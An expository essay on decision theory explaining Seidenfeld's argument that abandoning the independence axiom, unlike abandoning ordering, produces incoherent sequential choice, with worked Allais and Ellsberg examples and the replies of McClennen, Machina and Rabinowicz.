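# Seidenfeld's argument that giving up independence, but not ordering, leads to incoherent sequential choice

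## The two axioms and how decision trees test them

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under risk. An agent who follows it assigns each possible outcome a numerical utility, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest total. Decision theorists usually defend the theory by deriving it from a handful of axioms about preference. They prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms chooses as if making this calculation. Real choices often violate the axioms, and since the 1950s theorists have argued over whether the people making them are irrational or the axioms are mistaken.

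In 1988 Teddy Seidenfeld, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, asked what happens to an agent who gives up one of the axioms. The main candidates were ordering and independence. Ordering requires an agent to rank all her options on a single scale. Independence requires that her preference between two options stay the same when the same chance of a third is added to both. Seidenfeld argued that giving up independence makes an agent incoherent when she faces a sequence of choices, and that giving up ordering need not, at least in the version developed by the philosopher Isaac Levi.

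Most of the theorists Seidenfeld was answering had relaxed independence rather than ordering, to allow choices that expected utility theory forbids. *Decision Theory Without “Independence” or Without “Ordering”* (Seidenfeld 1988) lists among them the economists Maurice Allais and Mark Machina, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky with their prospect theory, and the philosopher Edward McClennen. Two puzzles, one due to Allais and the other to Daniel Ellsberg, had persuaded many theorists that sensible people violate independence.

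### Ordering and independence

XpZ is a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. X and Z may be plain outcomes, such as sums of money, or lotteries themselves.

Ordering requires preferences to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any options X and Y, an agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity means that if she finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then she finds X at least as good as Z. An agent violates completeness if, for example, she prefers neither a career in law nor a career in music but doesn't find them equally good either. If she did find them equally good, adding $10 to the lawyer's salary would make her prefer law. Because she doesn't, she still can't rank the two careers after the $10 is added.

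Independence is the axiom that an agent prefers X to Y exactly when she prefers XpZ to YpZ, for every Z and every p above zero. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, motivates it with a coin toss that sends the agent on one of two trips. Adding travel money to one trip improves the whole prospect, since the other trip and its probability stay the same. Rabinowicz (1995), in *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet*, a Swedish paper on Seidenfeld's argument, explains that what one outcome adds to the value of a lottery does not depend on what the lottery would have given instead. He adds that the axiom would be far less controversial, but also far weaker, if it covered only lotteries whose prizes are not themselves gambles.

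The third and last of the usual axioms is continuity. It says that if an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then the agent prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other mixture of X and Z. Gustafsson (2022) notes in *Money-Pump Arguments* that ordering, independence and continuity together entail expected utility theory for lotteries with finitely many outcomes.

### The Allais and Ellsberg choices

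Let X be $1 million for sure, let Y be a 10/11 chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing, and let Z be nothing. Let p be 0.11. Many people prefer X to Y because they don't want to run a 1/11 risk of getting nothing.

Mixing X with Z gives XpZ, an 11% chance of $1 million. Mixing Y with Z gives YpZ, an 11% chance of a 10/11 chance of $5 million, which comes to a 10% chance of $5 million. Many of the people who prefer X to Y prefer YpZ to XpZ, because both chances of winning are small and YpZ offers a prize five times as large with a chance only one percentage point lower. This pair of preferences violates independence.

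No choice of utilities makes these preferences consistent with maximising expected utility. Let the utility of nothing be 0, that of $1 million be 1, and that of $5 million be v. An expected utility maximiser who prefers X to Y must have 1 > (10/11)v, so v is below 1.1. If she also prefers YpZ to XpZ, she must have 0.10v > 0.11, so v is above 1.1. Ordinary risk aversion, where each extra dollar is worth less than the last, does not remove the contradiction, since it only lowers v.

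Allais posed the problem a little differently, with prizes of 100 million and 500 million francs. Later writers use dollars, and their first comparison is between $1 million for sure and a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the notation above, this is XpX against YpX, and the second comparison is still XpZ against YpZ. Someone who chooses the sure million in the first and YpZ in the second violates independence as stated here. But Gustafsson points out that she need not violate a weaker, one-way version of the axiom (if X is better than Y, then XpZ is better than YpZ) unless she also prefers one of X and Y to the other. Rabinowicz avoids this problem by asking about X and Y directly.

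The natural defence of these preferences is that a 1% chance of nothing matters more when the alternative is certain wealth than when nothing is the likely result anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes several ways to develop this defence. Some theorists appeal to regret, because losing is worse for someone who turned down a sure million. The philosopher Lara Buchak instead keeps the value of each outcome fixed but lets its contribution to the lottery's value depend on the other possible outcomes, which means weakening the independence axiom. Another reply is to include the regret in the description of the outcome. Winning nothing after turning down a sure million is then a different outcome from winning nothing otherwise, so the preferences don't violate independence. But redescribing outcomes this way can excuse almost any pattern of choice, which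 would leave the theory unable to guide decisions.

In Ellsberg's case, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather win $100 on red than on black, but would rather win $100 on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets differs from the first only in that both bets now also pay on yellow, so by independence anyone who prefers red to black should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". No single probability for black can explain both choices. Red has probability 1/3, so the first preference requires the probability of black to be below 1/3 and the second requires it to be above 1/3.

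People seem to prefer bets with known odds, which are 1/3 for red in the first pair and 2/3 for "black or yellow" in the second. One way to account for this preference is to represent the agent's uncertainty by a set of probability functions, with the probability of black ranging from 0 to 2/3. Philosophers call such states imprecise credences. They challenge ordering rather than independence, because red is the better bet on some functions in the set and black is better on others, so the agent may have no settled ranking of the two. Levi's rule for such agents permits any option that maximises expected utility on at least one function in the set.

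### An agent who does not look ahead

Someone with Allais's preferences likes X more than Y and YpZ more than XpZ. If independence rules out this combination, she can reject independence. To change her mind, a critic needs to show that her preferences make her lose something she cares about. Choices made in stages seem likely to show such a loss.

A decision tree is a diagram of a decision problem that unfolds in stages. At a choice node, conventionally drawn as a square, the agent picks a branch. At a chance node, drawn as a circle, an event outside her control determines which branch follows. A plan specifies which branch she picks at every choice node she could reach by following the plan.

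Rabinowicz sets out a simple tree of this kind, modelled on one in McClennen's 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. E is a chance event with probability 0.11 that doesn't matter to the agent in itself. At the first node she can go up or down. If she goes up and E does not happen, she gets Z. If she goes up and E happens, she reaches a second choice node, where she takes either X or Y. If she goes down, she has no further choices and gets X if E happens or Z if it does not, plus $10 either way. Her three plans are therefore to go up and take X if E happens, to go up and take Y if E happens, or to go down.

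| Plan | If E happens | If E does not happen | Prospect at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| r: go up, then take X | X | Z | XpZ |
| s: go up, then take Y | Y | Z | YpZ |
| t: go down | X plus $10 | Z plus $10 | XpZ plus $10 |

She prefers YpZ to XpZ, and $10 is too little to reverse that. So plan s looks best, and she goes up, intending to take Y if E happens. But if E does happen, she can choose between X and Y, and she takes X because she prefers it. If E does not happen, she gets Z. Going down would have given her the same outcomes without losing the $10, so she is $10 worse off whether or not E happens.

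Her preferences have not changed along the way, unlike those of Ulysses, the stock example in discussions of sequential choice, whose desire to sail home gives way when he hears the sirens. She preferred X to Y before she started, and since then E has only eliminated Z. At the first node she compared X and Y as parts of larger lotteries, and at the second she compares them by themselves. If she satisfied independence, the two comparisons would agree. She would then prefer XpZ to YpZ, so s would not appeal to her and she would go down and take the bonus.

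She cannot blame surprise either, because Rabinowicz stipulates that she knows the tree and the probability of E, that her moves do not affect that probability, and that her plan covers everything that happens. She starts to follow the plan, then departs from it when she meets a contingency it covers. Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency. The economist Peter Hammond based a theorem in favour of the full set of expected utility axioms on the requirement to avoid it.

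### Foresight and resolve

However, the agent can easily avoid the loss in this tree. Her error was to treat s as something she could do, when she could have seen from her own preferences that she would never finish it.

A sophisticated agent avoids this error by planning backward from the end of the tree and considering only the plans she expects to carry out. She prefers X to Y, so she will take X at the last choice node, which rules out s. The remaining plans are r, which is worth XpZ, and t, which is worth XpZ plus $10, so she goes down and collects the bonus. Her preferences still violate independence, but she suffers no sure loss.

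This reply applies beyond the one tree. To show that the fault lies in the agent's preferences, the critic has to assume that she knows the whole decision problem, because losing money to someone better informed need not be irrational. Gustafsson makes this observation about money pumps, which are series of choices in which an agent pays for what she could have kept for free. An agent who knows the whole set-up in advance can see which offers to refuse. A convincing argument against dropping independence therefore needs a tree in which looking ahead does not solve the problem.

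The agent with foresight ends up with XpZ plus $10, even though the tree also contains YpZ, the prospect she likes best. She would get YpZ if she could hand plan s to a robot, but she cannot get it while the second choice remains hers. A sophisticated agent accepts this and treats choosing among plans and choosing in stages as different problems, even when the prizes and probabilities are the same.

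In resolute choice, an agent chooses the best plan for the whole tree and carries it out, even where she would choose differently if the tree began at that point. Here she goes up and, if E happens, takes Y, which has a one-in-eleven risk of paying nothing. Someone with the same tastes who started at that node would take the million. Her plan gives her the prospect she wanted at the start, a 10% chance of $5 million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a worry about what it could mean to choose against one's own preferences for the sake of a plan. McClennen, the main defender of resolute choice, replies that an agent can bring her later preferences into line with the plan she has adopted.

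Both agents escape the sure loss, so the simplest argument against dropping independence fails. In a review of the axioms, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld nevertheless concluded that independence is necessary to prevent a form of Dutch book, a combination of bets that loses for certain, in sequential problems. They then examined what follows from giving up ordering. The journal that published Seidenfeld's 1988 paper also printed replies from McClennen, who would give up independence, and Hammond, who would keep both axioms. An *Editors' Note* in the journal presents weakening ordering and giving up independence as the two main lines of revision. Steele's *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010) later compared the same two approaches, using the later "cumulative" form of prospect theory, which relaxes independence, and Levi's theory, which relaxes ordering.

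Seidenfeld asked whether it matters which of the two axioms a theorist drops. Decision trees would give little reason to prefer dropping one over the other if every departure from expected utility theory led to the same trouble in them, or if foresight removed the trouble in every case. He thought there was a difference, but that the tree above could not show it because the agent strictly prefers X to Y at the second node and so knows what she will do there. His test depends on later nodes where she finds the best options equally good.

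## Seidenfeld's case for keeping independence and giving up ordering

Rabinowicz illustrates Seidenfeld's argument with a tree slightly different from the one in the 1988 paper. X, Y and Z are the Allais prizes from before: $1 million for sure, a 10/11 chance of $5 million, and nothing. E again has probability 0.11. The agent can go up, or pay a small fee, say $10, to go down. Either way, she gets Z unless E happens. If E happens, she chooses between X and Y if she went up, and between Y and nothing if she went down.

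A sophisticated agent with Allais's preferences plans by working backward from her later choices. At the upper node she would take X. At the lower node she would take Y, since she prefers a gamble on $5 million to getting nothing. Going up gives her XpZ, and going down gives her YpZ less the $10 fee. She prefers YpZ to XpZ even after paying the fee, so she goes down.

We now replace Y at the lower node with $Y, the sum of money she finds exactly as good as Y. She prefers a sure million to Y, so $Y must be less than a million. Rabinowicz suggests six or seven hundred thousand dollars. She now goes up, because going up gives her an 11% chance of $1 million, while going down gives her an 11% chance of $Y, less the fee.

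The replacement reversed her first move, although she would not have cared which of Y and $Y she found at the lower node.

### The same tree with numbers

For illustration, let the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 1.2. Suppose the agent values a chance q of a prize by multiplying the prize's utility by w(q) = exp(−(−ln q)^0.65) instead of q. Curves of this shape are common in prospect theory, and they overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. For example, w(0.10) is about 0.179, w(0.11) about 0.188, and w(10/11) about 0.805.

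Y then has a utility of 1.2 × 0.805, or about 0.966. That is less than 1, so she prefers X. The sum $Y is exactly as good as Y, so it also has a utility of about 0.966.

| First move | What she takes if E happens | Overall chance and prize | Value before the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | X | 11% chance of $1 million | 0.188 |
| Down, with Y at the lower node | Y | 10% chance of $5 million | 0.215 |
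| Down, with $Y at the lower node | $Y | 11% chance of $Y | 0.181 |

Going up is worth more than one version of going down and less than the other. An expected utility maximiser could not be in this position, because if Y and $Y are equally good for her, an 11% chance of one is as good as an 11% chance of the other.

### What Seidenfeld counts as incoherent

The agent has violated dynamic substitution, the principle that a plan stays admissible when an option at a later choice node is replaced by one she finds equally good. The plan of going down and taking the prize was admissible with Y in it but is not with $Y. Seidenfeld holds that sequential coherence requires this principle, because an agent's choices in a tree should not depend on which of several equally good options appears at later nodes. He blames her preferences, not her backward planning.

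The difficulty is sharper if the lower node offers both Y and $Y. Once there, she has no reason to prefer one to the other. But at the start, she should go down if she is going to take Y and up if she is going to take $Y. Her first move therefore depends on how she will later choose between options she will then find equally good. Steele, in *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice*, takes the crux of Seidenfeld's argument to be how we model such choices. Critics replied that dynamic substitution is too close to independence to support it. Seidenfeld tried to prove the principle separately, and the dispute over that attempt was still going on when Rabinowicz (2000) answered him again in *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents*.

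Seidenfeld shows that every sophisticated agent who keeps ordering and violates independence will violate dynamic substitution in some tree. The result rests on four assumptions about the agent. Her preferences satisfy ordering. Every lottery has a money equivalent, a sum she finds equally good. She respects dominance, so she prefers a chance of a larger sum to the same chance of a smaller one. And she reduces compound lotteries, treating a lottery over lotteries as the single lottery with the same overall chances.

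An example shows roughly why these are enough. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y but does not prefer XpZ to YpZ, and $X and $Y are the money equivalents of X and Y.

1. By ordering, she prefers $X to $Y, so $X is the larger sum.
2. By dominance, she prefers $XpZ to $YpZ.
3. Suppose that replacing a lottery with its money equivalent never mattered. Then XpZ would be as good as $XpZ, and YpZ as good as $YpZ.
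4. By ordering again, she would prefer XpZ to YpZ, which she does not.

So at least one of the two replacements changes the value of the larger lottery. To turn this into a violation, we can build a tree in which one branch leads to that lottery through a later choice node, and the other offers something she ranks between the lottery's values before and after the replacement. The replacement will then reverse her first move. The only other way to violate independence is to find X and Y equally good while preferring one of XpZ and YpZ to the other, and in that case X and Y are themselves the pair to swap.

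Seidenfeld's argument depends on reduction. In the numerical example, the agent values YpZ at 0.215 because she treats it as a 10% chance of $5 million. If she evaluated it in stages, she would first value Y at 0.966 and then multiply by w(0.11), which gives 0.181, the same as for $Y. She would then go up in both trees. Someone who wants to keep Allais's choices could escape the argument this way, but she would have to say that a 10% chance of $5 million is worth more when it comes in one step than when it comes in two.

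### Neither certain regret nor a sure loss

The agent who goes down in the first tree has another problem, easily confused with this one, which is that she will at some point wish she had gone up, whether or not E happens. If E does not happen, she is down $10, when going up would have left her even. If E does happen, she has to choose between Y and nothing, each less the $10 fee, when going up would have let her choose between X and Y without paying it.

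Rabinowicz calls this embarrassing, but thinks she may be able to live with it, because the regret need not last. If Y pays out, she has $5 million less $10, which is more than the million she knows she would have taken had she gone up. He also does not think Seidenfeld's criticism depends on regret. The regret arises within a single tree, whereas the incoherence is between her choices in two trees that differ only by a swap she doesn't care about.

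She has not suffered a Dutch book either. Going up and then taking Y would have given her the same results as going down, without the fee, whatever happened, but she would not have carried out that plan. Compared with what she would actually have got by going up, going down leaves her worse off in some cases and $4 million better off in others. So Seidenfeld cannot rely on the badness of a certain loss, and has to persuade us that dynamic substitution is itself a requirement of rationality.

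### Levi's rule

Seidenfeld also argues that an agent can give up ordering without incoherent sequential choice by following Levi's rule of E-admissibility (E for expectation). An option is E-admissible if it maximises expected utility on at least one probability function in the agent's set. If the set contains only one function, the rule is the same as expected utility maximisation.

In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues illustrate the rule with a choice among three options. The agent judges only that the probability x of an event E lies between 0.25 and 0.75.

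| Option | If E happens | If E does not happen | Expected utility | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | x | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 − x | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Offered only A and C, she may take either, because C is better when x is below 0.4 and A is better when x is above 0.4. Offered only B and C, she may again take either. But if all three are available, she is not permitted to take C, because whatever x is, either A or B has an expected utility of at least 0.5.

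No ranking of the three options could produce this pattern, because if C were at least as good as both A and B, it would be among the best of the three. An agent who uses Levi's rule gives up ordering in the sense that whether she finds an option acceptable depends on what else is available. In a choice between A and C, she may choose either, but this doesn't mean she finds them equally good. If every payoff of A were increased by 0.01, she could still choose either.

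Independence holds because she compares options on one probability function at a time. On any one function, the expected utility of XpZ is p times that of X plus (1 − p) times that of Z. When she compares XpZ with YpZ, the Z term is the same for both and cancels. So on every function in the set, X has higher expected utility than Y exactly when XpZ has higher expected utility than YpZ. Schervish and colleagues draw the related conclusion that if neither of two options is E-admissible, a lottery between them is not E-admissible either.

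The agent also passes Seidenfeld's test. Two options are equally good for her only if they have the same expected utility on every function in her set. Swapping one for the other at a later node therefore does not change the plan's value on any function, and so cannot make an admissible plan inadmissible. Swapping A for C could, but the test does not cover that swap because she does not find them equally good. His argument against violators of independence also does not apply here, because A has no money equivalent. A sure payment worth 0.3 is neither better than A, nor worse, nor equally good, and the same is true of one worth 0.7.

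The odds in Allais's problem are known, so a set of probability functions does not help to accommodate his choices. But Levi's rule also extends to agents whose utilities are unsettled. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, describe such agents with a set of pairs, each a probability function and a utility function. Suppose that, with the utility of $1 million set at 1, the utility of $5 million lies anywhere between 1.05 and 1.2. The tipping point for both of Allais's comparisons is 1.1, so the agent may choose either option in each. She may take the sure million in one and the 10% chance of $5 million in the other without violating independence, but she may also do the opposite. People who make Allais's choices usually think they have a preference. Levi's rule does not give them one, and implies only that their choices are not irrational. This permissiveness has its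 own difficulties over time, which the philosopher Adam Elga later showed with two bets offered one after the other.

### Paying to avoid information

An agent with imprecise credences could instead keep ordering by using Γ-maximin, which gives a complete ranking of the options by their lowest expected utility over the set. In the example, the agent would choose C, which scores 0.4, while A and B each score 0.25.

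The rule violates independence. If a fair coin decides between A and B, the resulting lottery, A½B, pays 1 with probability one half whatever x is, so its lowest expected utility is 0.5. If the coin decides between C and B instead, the lowest expected utility of the lottery, C½B, is half of 0.4 plus half of 0.25, or 0.325. A Γ-maximin agent prefers C to A but prefers A½B to C½B. The preference reverses because mixing A with B turns two gambles with unknown odds into one with known odds, which raises the lowest expected utility.

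Ordinary Dutch books cannot distinguish the two rules. Schervish and colleagues prove that an agent who follows either rule, and accepts only bets she strictly favours over not betting, will never accept a finite set of bets that together lose for sure. Under either rule, each bet she accepts has positive expected utility on every probability function in her set. The sum of those bets therefore does too, which would be impossible if it lost in every case.

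Sequences of choices do distinguish the rules. Seidenfeld compared them in a decision tree built around A½B, the lottery that pays 1 if the coin lands heads and E happens, or if it lands tails and E does not. The agent can buy the lottery now for 0.40, or she can first see how the coin lands, at no charge, and then decide whether to buy the lottery for 0.35.

Waiting would let her see how the coin lands and pay less, but she would then decline to buy. If the coin lands heads, the lottery becomes A, and its chance of paying spreads from exactly 0.5 to anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, an effect that statisticians call dilation. At a price of 0.35 she might be buying at an expected loss of 0.10, so under Γ-maximin she declines. If the coin lands tails, the lottery becomes B, and she declines for the same reason. She foresees that waiting will get her nothing, while buying now has an expected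 profit of 0.10, so she buys now for 0.40 rather than see the coin and buy for 0.35.

Bradley and Steele show that the loss can be larger. In their example, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black, but nobody knows how the black marbles are divided between the urns. A coin toss determines which urn a marble is drawn from, and a bet wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The bet has an expected value of 1 until the agent learns which urn was chosen, so a Γ-maximin agent would pay any amount less than 1 to avoid learning this.

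They trace this aversion to the failure of independence in general. In a decision tree they adapt from Seidenfeld, an agent strictly prefers X to Y and YpZ to XpZ. She can either learn whether the p-event has happened before she chooses, or pay a small fee to choose between XpZ and YpZ beforehand. She pays the fee because she knows she would take X if she learned that the event had happened.

### What may she assume about her own later choice?

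Seidenfeld argued that E-admissibility does better in the coin tree. If the agent waits to see the coin, she can buy the lottery however it lands, for an expected profit of 0.5 − 0.35 = 0.15. On some functions in her set, she could do better by buying only after heads or only after tails. Waiting is therefore worth at least 0.15 on every function, compared with 0.10 for buying now, so she should wait.

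This assumes that she will make good use of the coin's result, which her own rule does not guarantee. After heads, buying has an expected profit somewhere between −0.10 and 0.40, so her rule allows her either to buy or to decline. The same is true after tails. The value of waiting depends on which she does.

| What she does after seeing the coin | Value if P(E) is 0.5 | Value if P(E) is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
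| Buys either way | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Buys only after heads | 0.075 | 0.20 |
| Buys only after tails | 0.075 | −0.05 |
| Never buys | 0 | 0 |

Seidenfeld gets his figure of at least 0.15 by taking the best row in each column. Bradley and Steele object to this reasoning. They compare the agent to a committee with one member for each probability function. Every member would vote to see the coin if that member alone were to decide afterwards. But the whole committee will decide, so each member has to allow for it making what that member considers a bad decision.

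On their own account, waiting has a set of possible values on each probability function, one for each permissible way she could continue. One option beats another on a function only if its lowest value is above the other's highest. In the coin tree, when P(E) is 0.5, waiting is worth anything from 0 to 0.15 and buying now is worth 0.10, so neither beats the other. The same is true on every other function in the set, so she may either wait and see the coin or pay to avoid seeing it.

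Still, they prove that a rule like Levi's never requires her to pay. The proof builds on a 1967 theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which shows that free information never lowers expected utility for an agent with a single probability function, because she can fit her choice to whatever she learns. For any function in the imprecise agent's set, the act that is best on that function is among those she may choose, whatever she learns. The possible values of learning therefore include the value of following that function throughout, which by Good's theorem is at least as high as the value of not learning. So refusing the information is never better than accepting it. Bradley and Steele think that no plausible rule for imprecise credences can do better.

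The two rules therefore still differ, though less than Seidenfeld claimed. Γ-maximin requires the agent to pay to avoid the coin, while E-admissibility only allows it. Levi's full theory may not keep even this advantage, because E-admissibility is only its first stage, as Schervish and colleagues note. When several options pass, Levi lets the agent use further considerations such as security, which favours the option with the better worst case. An agent who always did this would decline to buy after heads and after tails, since declining cannot lose her anything. If she foresaw that, waiting would be worth 0 to her on every function in her set, and she would have to pay the 0.40.

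## The case for giving up independence: McClennen, Machina and Rabinowicz

McClennen (1988), in *Ordering and Independence*, replied to Seidenfeld that someone who appeals to dynamic substitution to defend independence is begging the question.

Anyone who accepts independence thinks that swapping a prize at a chance node for an equally good one leaves the lottery just as good. The agent with Allais's preferences rejects this, since she finds Y and $Y equally good but prefers YpZ to $YpZ. Rabinowicz puts the objection on McClennen's behalf: if a swap at a chance node can change what a plan is worth to her, why should a swap at a choice node be any different? Seen from the start of the tree, both swaps replace a 10% chance of $5 million with an 11% chance of $Y, whether someone hands her the prize or she picks it herself.

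Seidenfeld could answer that choice nodes are different because the agent will choose again when she reaches them, and will then be indifferent between Y and $Y. But this assumes that she chooses as if the tree began at that node, and McClennen's resolute agent doesn't.

In Seidenfeld's tree, the resolute agent can plan to go up and take Y if E happens, a plan the sophisticated agent had to rule out. This gives her YpZ without the fee. Replacing Y with $Y at the lower node doesn't affect her, because she doesn't plan to go there. If we make the replacement at the upper node, she will pay the fee and go down. This doesn't violate dynamic substitution, though it appears to, because the principle covers only options she finds equally good at the node in question. Once she has adopted a plan, she ranks the options at the upper node by what they contribute to the whole lottery she started with,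 and by that ranking Y is better than $Y.

McClennen still has to explain why the past should affect her ranking.

### Risks already borne

Machina (1989) gave an explanation a year later in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*. He was surveying a family of arguments against dropping independence rather than replying to Seidenfeld.

One of the oldest of these arguments comes from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. Lotito retells it in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If the agent draws an orange ball, she gets some prize Q. If she draws a white one, she chooses between $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. At 8:55 she announces what she would choose after a white ball, at 9:00 she draws a ball, and at 9:05 she chooses if it is white. Raiffa asked whether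 her choice at 9:05 should depend on Q. If it shouldn't, and if she should announce at 8:55 what she will want at 9:05, then her announcement shouldn't depend on Q either. But an agent with Allais's preferences would announce the sure million when Q is $1 million and the gamble when Q is nothing.

Machina answers that the choice at 9:05 may depend on Q. Raiffa's argument relies on treating the rest of the tree as a new problem. Machina, following Hammond, calls this assumption consequentialism and argues that it amounts to independence applied over time, so people who reject independence have no reason to accept it. Gul and Lantto, in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990), found this argument compelling.

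Machina holds that a risk the agent has run, but which did not materialize, is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", and that it still counts when she evaluates what is left. At each choice node she evaluates the whole original lottery, including the branches she did not reach. In the numerical example, after E she therefore compares an 11% chance of $1 million, worth 0.188, with a 10% chance of $5 million, worth 0.215, rather than comparing X and Y on their own. She takes Y, as she planned. Lotito regards this as substantially the same theory as resolute choice, formalized differently.

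To make the idea intuitive, Machina describes a mother with one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She thinks it equally good for either child to have it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to one of them outright. This violates independence, which allows her to prefer the coin toss to giving Abigail the treat only if she would prefer Benjamin to have it.

She tosses the coin and Abigail wins. Benjamin reminds his mother that she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. If she treated the rest of the tree as a new problem, she would have to agree, and after the next toss the loser could ask for another. Machina expects her to tell Benjamin that he has had his chance.

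Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, explain what would be wrong with a second toss. If the mother tosses again whenever Abigail wins the first time, Benjamin's overall chance is 1/2 plus half of 1/2, or 3/4, and Abigail's is 1/4. The first toss gave the children equal chances, and the mother preserves that equality only if she acts on the result. She can therefore foresee that she will have good reason to keep to her plan, and keep to it.

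The example is easier to accept than the general theory. We could include what the mother owes Abigail in the description of the outcomes, so that getting the treat after a fair toss differs from getting it any other way. Bradley and Stefánsson allow for this, and on that description the mother need not violate independence. But the agent in Allais's problem has nobody to be fair to. She can have a million dollars, and Machina has to say that having just escaped an 89% risk of getting nothing gives her a reason to gamble instead. Some people may feel that it does, but the mother's case does little to persuade others.

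She may also not manage to keep to her plan. Rabinowicz (1995), in *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too*, argues that an agent can combine resolute choice with foresight, which McClennen and Machina present as rivals. His "wise" agent adjusts her preferences to her plans to a greater or lesser degree, and takes account of this when she predicts her later choices. She can plan on taking Y after E if she expects to do so, but if she expects to weaken and take the million, she takes that into account when choosing her plan.

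### Seidenfeld's proof

None of this helps the agent Seidenfeld had in mind, a sophisticated agent whose later preferences take no account of the past. In his rejoinder, Seidenfeld (1988) tried to show that three premises she already accepts commit her to dynamic substitution. The premises are that her preferences over plans form a single ordering, that she plans backward, and that her preferences stay the same throughout the tree.

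The proof, which Rabinowicz quotes, begins with two plans that differ only at one later choice node, where the first takes Y and the second takes $Y.

1. Build a tree in which she can start on either plan or take a third option that is worse than both.
2. She finds Y and $Y equally good, and stability means that she still will at the later node. So she may take either one there.
3. The plans are otherwise the same, so by backward planning both are admissible at the start, and the third option is not.
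4. By ordering, two plans that are admissible in the same choice are equally good.
5. Ordering also makes "equally good" transitive, so the result extends to swaps at several nodes. And an ordering never permits one of two equally good plans while ruling out the other. This gives dynamic substitution.

Independence is not one of the proof's premises. If the proof works, McClennen's charge of begging the question fails, at least for sophisticated agents. The proof does not apply to a resolute agent, because she doesn't plan backward.

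### Three ways to treat a tie

Rabinowicz thinks the proof goes wrong at the third step. His example is a tree in which the agent can stop and get nothing, or go on. If she goes on and E happens, she chooses between Y and $Y. If E doesn't happen, she gets nothing. Her two plans for going on are to take Y, which gives her YpZ, and to take $Y, which gives her $YpZ.

At the second node, she will have no reason to take one option rather than the other. To plan backward, she has to assume something about which she will take, and Rabinowicz considers three possibilities.

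She could solve the tree once for each of the tied options, working out what going on is worth if she will take Y, and then what it is worth if she will take $Y. This assumes that she will follow a plan as long as she has no reason to depart from it. She loses nothing at the second node by taking Y, so if she plans to take Y she can rely on herself to do so. Both plans are then feasible, but only the plan to take Y is admissible, because YpZ is better than $YpZ. So the third step of the proof fails.

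Rabinowicz suspects that Seidenfeld would not grant that she can rely on herself in this way. Suppose instead that she thinks she is equally likely to choose each of the tied options. Then she cannot expect to carry out either plan, so neither is feasible, and only feasible plans can be admissible. At the start, she can only decide to go on and take one or the other. The third step fails again, since it needs both plans to be admissible.

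We could rescue that step by counting as feasible every plan that she might carry out, which makes both plans feasible. But it would be odd to value a plan as if she were certain to complete it when she has an even chance of doing something else. Rabinowicz values a plan by what she can expect if she starts on it, which is a 5% chance of $5 million, a 5.5% chance of $Y, and otherwise nothing. This prospect is the same for both plans and better than stopping, so both are admissible and the third step holds.

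But the value of a plan now depends on which other plans are available, so the ordering premise is no longer plausible. Rabinowicz shows this by making the option of stopping slightly better than $YpZ. In the numerical example, stopping can be worth 0.19, while going on with both Y and $Y available is worth about 0.208 if she weights the two prizes as cumulative prospect theory does.

| Options at the second node | Value of going on | Value of stopping | What she does |
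|---|---|---|---|
| Y and $Y | 0.208 | 0.19 | Goes on |
| Only Y | 0.215 | 0.19 | Goes on |
| Only $Y | 0.181 | 0.19 | Stops |

Going on and taking $Y is admissible when Y is also available and inadmissible when it isn't. When only one of the two is available, swapping Y for $Y changes the agent's first move, which dynamic substitution forbids. So the proof either fails at the third step or requires an ordering of plans that the agent has no reason to accept. Rabinowicz argued this in his 1995 papers and again in *On Seidenfeld's Criticism of Sophisticated Violations of the Independence Axiom* (1997).

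### Seidenfeld's two replies

The first treatment of ties is the most attractive for someone who violates independence, because it lets her get YpZ. It also makes her slightly resolute, since she takes Y at the second node only because she planned to. Seidenfeld objected that this conflicts with his assumption of stable preferences.

Seidenfeld (2000), in *Substitution of indifferent options at choice nodes and admissibility*, considers an agent who finds a and b equally good but prefers an even chance of f or b to an even chance of f or a. He argues that if she plans backward, she can't remain indifferent between a and b at every choice node. His argument relies on rules for breaking ties, which he thinks we need to detect indifference even in a single choice, because someone who takes b may prefer it or may just have had to take something. If an agent always takes b at a certain node because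 her plan is worth more that way, we would naturally suspect that she prefers b there. Her preferences would then have changed, and his proof was never meant to cover such an agent.

Rabinowicz replied by clarifying what it means for preferences to be stable. It seems possible to settle a tie in advance without changing one's preferences. Someone may decide at breakfast to walk home through the park, and do so even though, at the corner, she would be just as happy to take the street. We could test this by offering her a dollar to take the street. If she accepts the bonus however small we make it, she was following her plan and had not come to prefer the park. An agent who plans on Y could pass the same test with $Y.

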